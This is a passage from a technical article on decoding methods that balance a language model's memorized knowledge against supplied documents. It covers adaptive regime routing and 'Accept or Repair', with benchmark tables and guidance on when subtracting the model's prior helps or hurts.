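Two methods from 2026 try to limit the damage when the baseline is the same model without the document. Jiang and colleagues, who had found large losses from existing methods on ordinary questions, propose letting the adjustment go in either direction. They write the combined score as

(1 − τ) log p(without the document) + τ log p(with the document)

where τ is 1 + α. Above 1, the formula subtracts the prior. Between 0 and 1, it averages the two runs, which moves the answer back towards memory. Their method, adaptive regime routing, compares the highest probability in each run. If the run with the document is more confident, it sets τ above 1, and otherwise below. The divergence determines how far τ moves from 1.

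The method keeps the right answer in the diagnosis example because the highest probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with the tests, which puts τ below 1. In the World Cup example, the highest probability also falls, from 0.70 without the document to 0.50 with it, so the method would raise the outdated answer "two" from 0.50 to about 0.56. Confidence is some evidence of being right, but the method can't distinguish the sound prior in the first example from the outdated one in the second.

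To test this, Jiang and colleagues first identified what information each model had memorized, then sorted the questions by whether that memory or the document was wrong. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct answer.

| Model and method | Only document right | Only memory right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, greedy decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama3-8B, context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
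| Llama3-8B, adaptive regime routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greedy decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware decoding | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive regime routing | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

With greedy decoding, the models already abandoned nearly every correct answer they had memorized when the document contradicted it. Given a misleading text about Lyon, all four models named Lyon as the capital of France. Subtracting the prior could do little further damage in these cases, but it also couldn't help, because it only moves answers further from what the model memorized.

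Averaging recovers some of these answers. A fixed τ of 0.75 raised Llama3-8B to 18% on the questions where only memory was right, and it scored 71% where only the document was right. Adaptive regime routing did better on both, so choosing the direction for each token helped. Even with routing, all four models still failed on at least two thirds of the questions where only memory was right. On Natural Questions, where the supplied passages are reliable, routing lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4 to 48.4. Over all five tests, it clearly beat greedy decoding only with Llama3-8B, and was within 0.3 points of greedy decoding with the other three models.

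### Keeping answers that the passage supports

*Accept or Repair* leaves most answers unchanged. The model first answers normally, and the method keeps that answer if its words appear in the passage. If they don't, the method tries context-aware decoding. If that answer also fails the check, it tries a version that subtracts the scores the model gives when told to ignore the passage. It also rejects a replacement that repeats the model's answer from memory when the passage favours a different one.

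One test question asks how many games in a row a university's women's basketball team has won. The passage mentions the team's "two longest winning streaks" and says that the longest was 111 games. Qwen3-8B correctly answered "111", but context-aware decoding changed this to "two". *Accept or Repair* keeps "111" because it is in the passage. ("Two" is in the passage as well, so the check protects a good first answer but wouldn't have caught the bad one.)

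Across six models, context-aware decoding raised average scores by 7.8 points on passages with altered facts but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it made 12.2% of previously correct answers wrong. The method in *Accept or Repair* raised scores by 12.5 points on altered passages and 2.3 points on ordinary ones, where it made 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. The losses from context-aware decoding were larger for answers to which the model also gave a high probability without the passage. In these cases memory and passage agree, and the prior is most likely to be knowledge.

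Much of the benefit came from checking whether answers were supported. Replacing unsupported answers with new ordinary samples, without subtraction, gave an average of 71.0 over both kinds of passage, compared with 70.3 for context-aware decoding on every answer and 67.5 for ordinary sampling. Using subtraction to generate the replacements raised the average to 74.9. Subtraction therefore seems to work better for producing a second attempt than when applied to every token.

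All these scores count the passage's answer as correct, even when the researchers had altered it. Given a misleading text about Lyon, the method would keep "Lyon" and might reject "Paris". The method suits tasks such as summarising a contract, where the user wants to know what the text says, but arbitration is more suitable for questions about the world, where the text is only one source. Checking for exact words also works only for short answers, and *Accept or Repair* acknowledges that longer or reworded answers would need a different test.

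### Deciding whether to subtract

Whether to subtract the prior depends on the purpose of the comparison. The log-ratio is suitable for finding out whether a document or a chain of thought affected an answer, even if the prior was sound, though reporting the two probabilities with it helps. In the diagnosis example, a doctor who reads "from 1% to 10%" can see both that the tests mattered and that the rare illness remains unlikely. A developer who uses the log-ratio to choose an answer, or to reward a model for choosing one, needs a reason to think that the prior deserves less weight.

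One possible reason to correct for the prior is that it doesn't hold where people will use the system. The illness may have become more common, the exam may now use each answer letter equally often, or the fact may have changed since training. If the new base rates are known, they can replace the old ones directly. For facts, Lai and Huang's tests of GPT-5.1 suggest that a model's memory is more worth keeping for events before its training data ended. If a prior is only partly out of date, assuming that all answers are equally likely will usually overcorrect.

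Even when the prior is sound, the model may combine it badly with the evidence. Developers can check this on real user questions with known answers. If answers that the model rates at 80% with the evidence are right about 80% of the time, and the same holds at other confidence levels and for different kinds of question, then its most probable answer is already the best choice, and any subtraction that changes it will lower accuracy on average. If the model keeps giving remembered answers that the evidence contradicts, a positive α may help. If it follows false documents too often, α should be negative, which averages the runs with and without the evidence.

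The check should therefore include zero and negative values of α and count fixed and broken answers separately, as the audio tests did. Positive values may fix many answers on some questions and break as many on others. In that case, no single value of α will work, and the system needs information about which source to trust, such as a document's date, its publisher's record or a second source.
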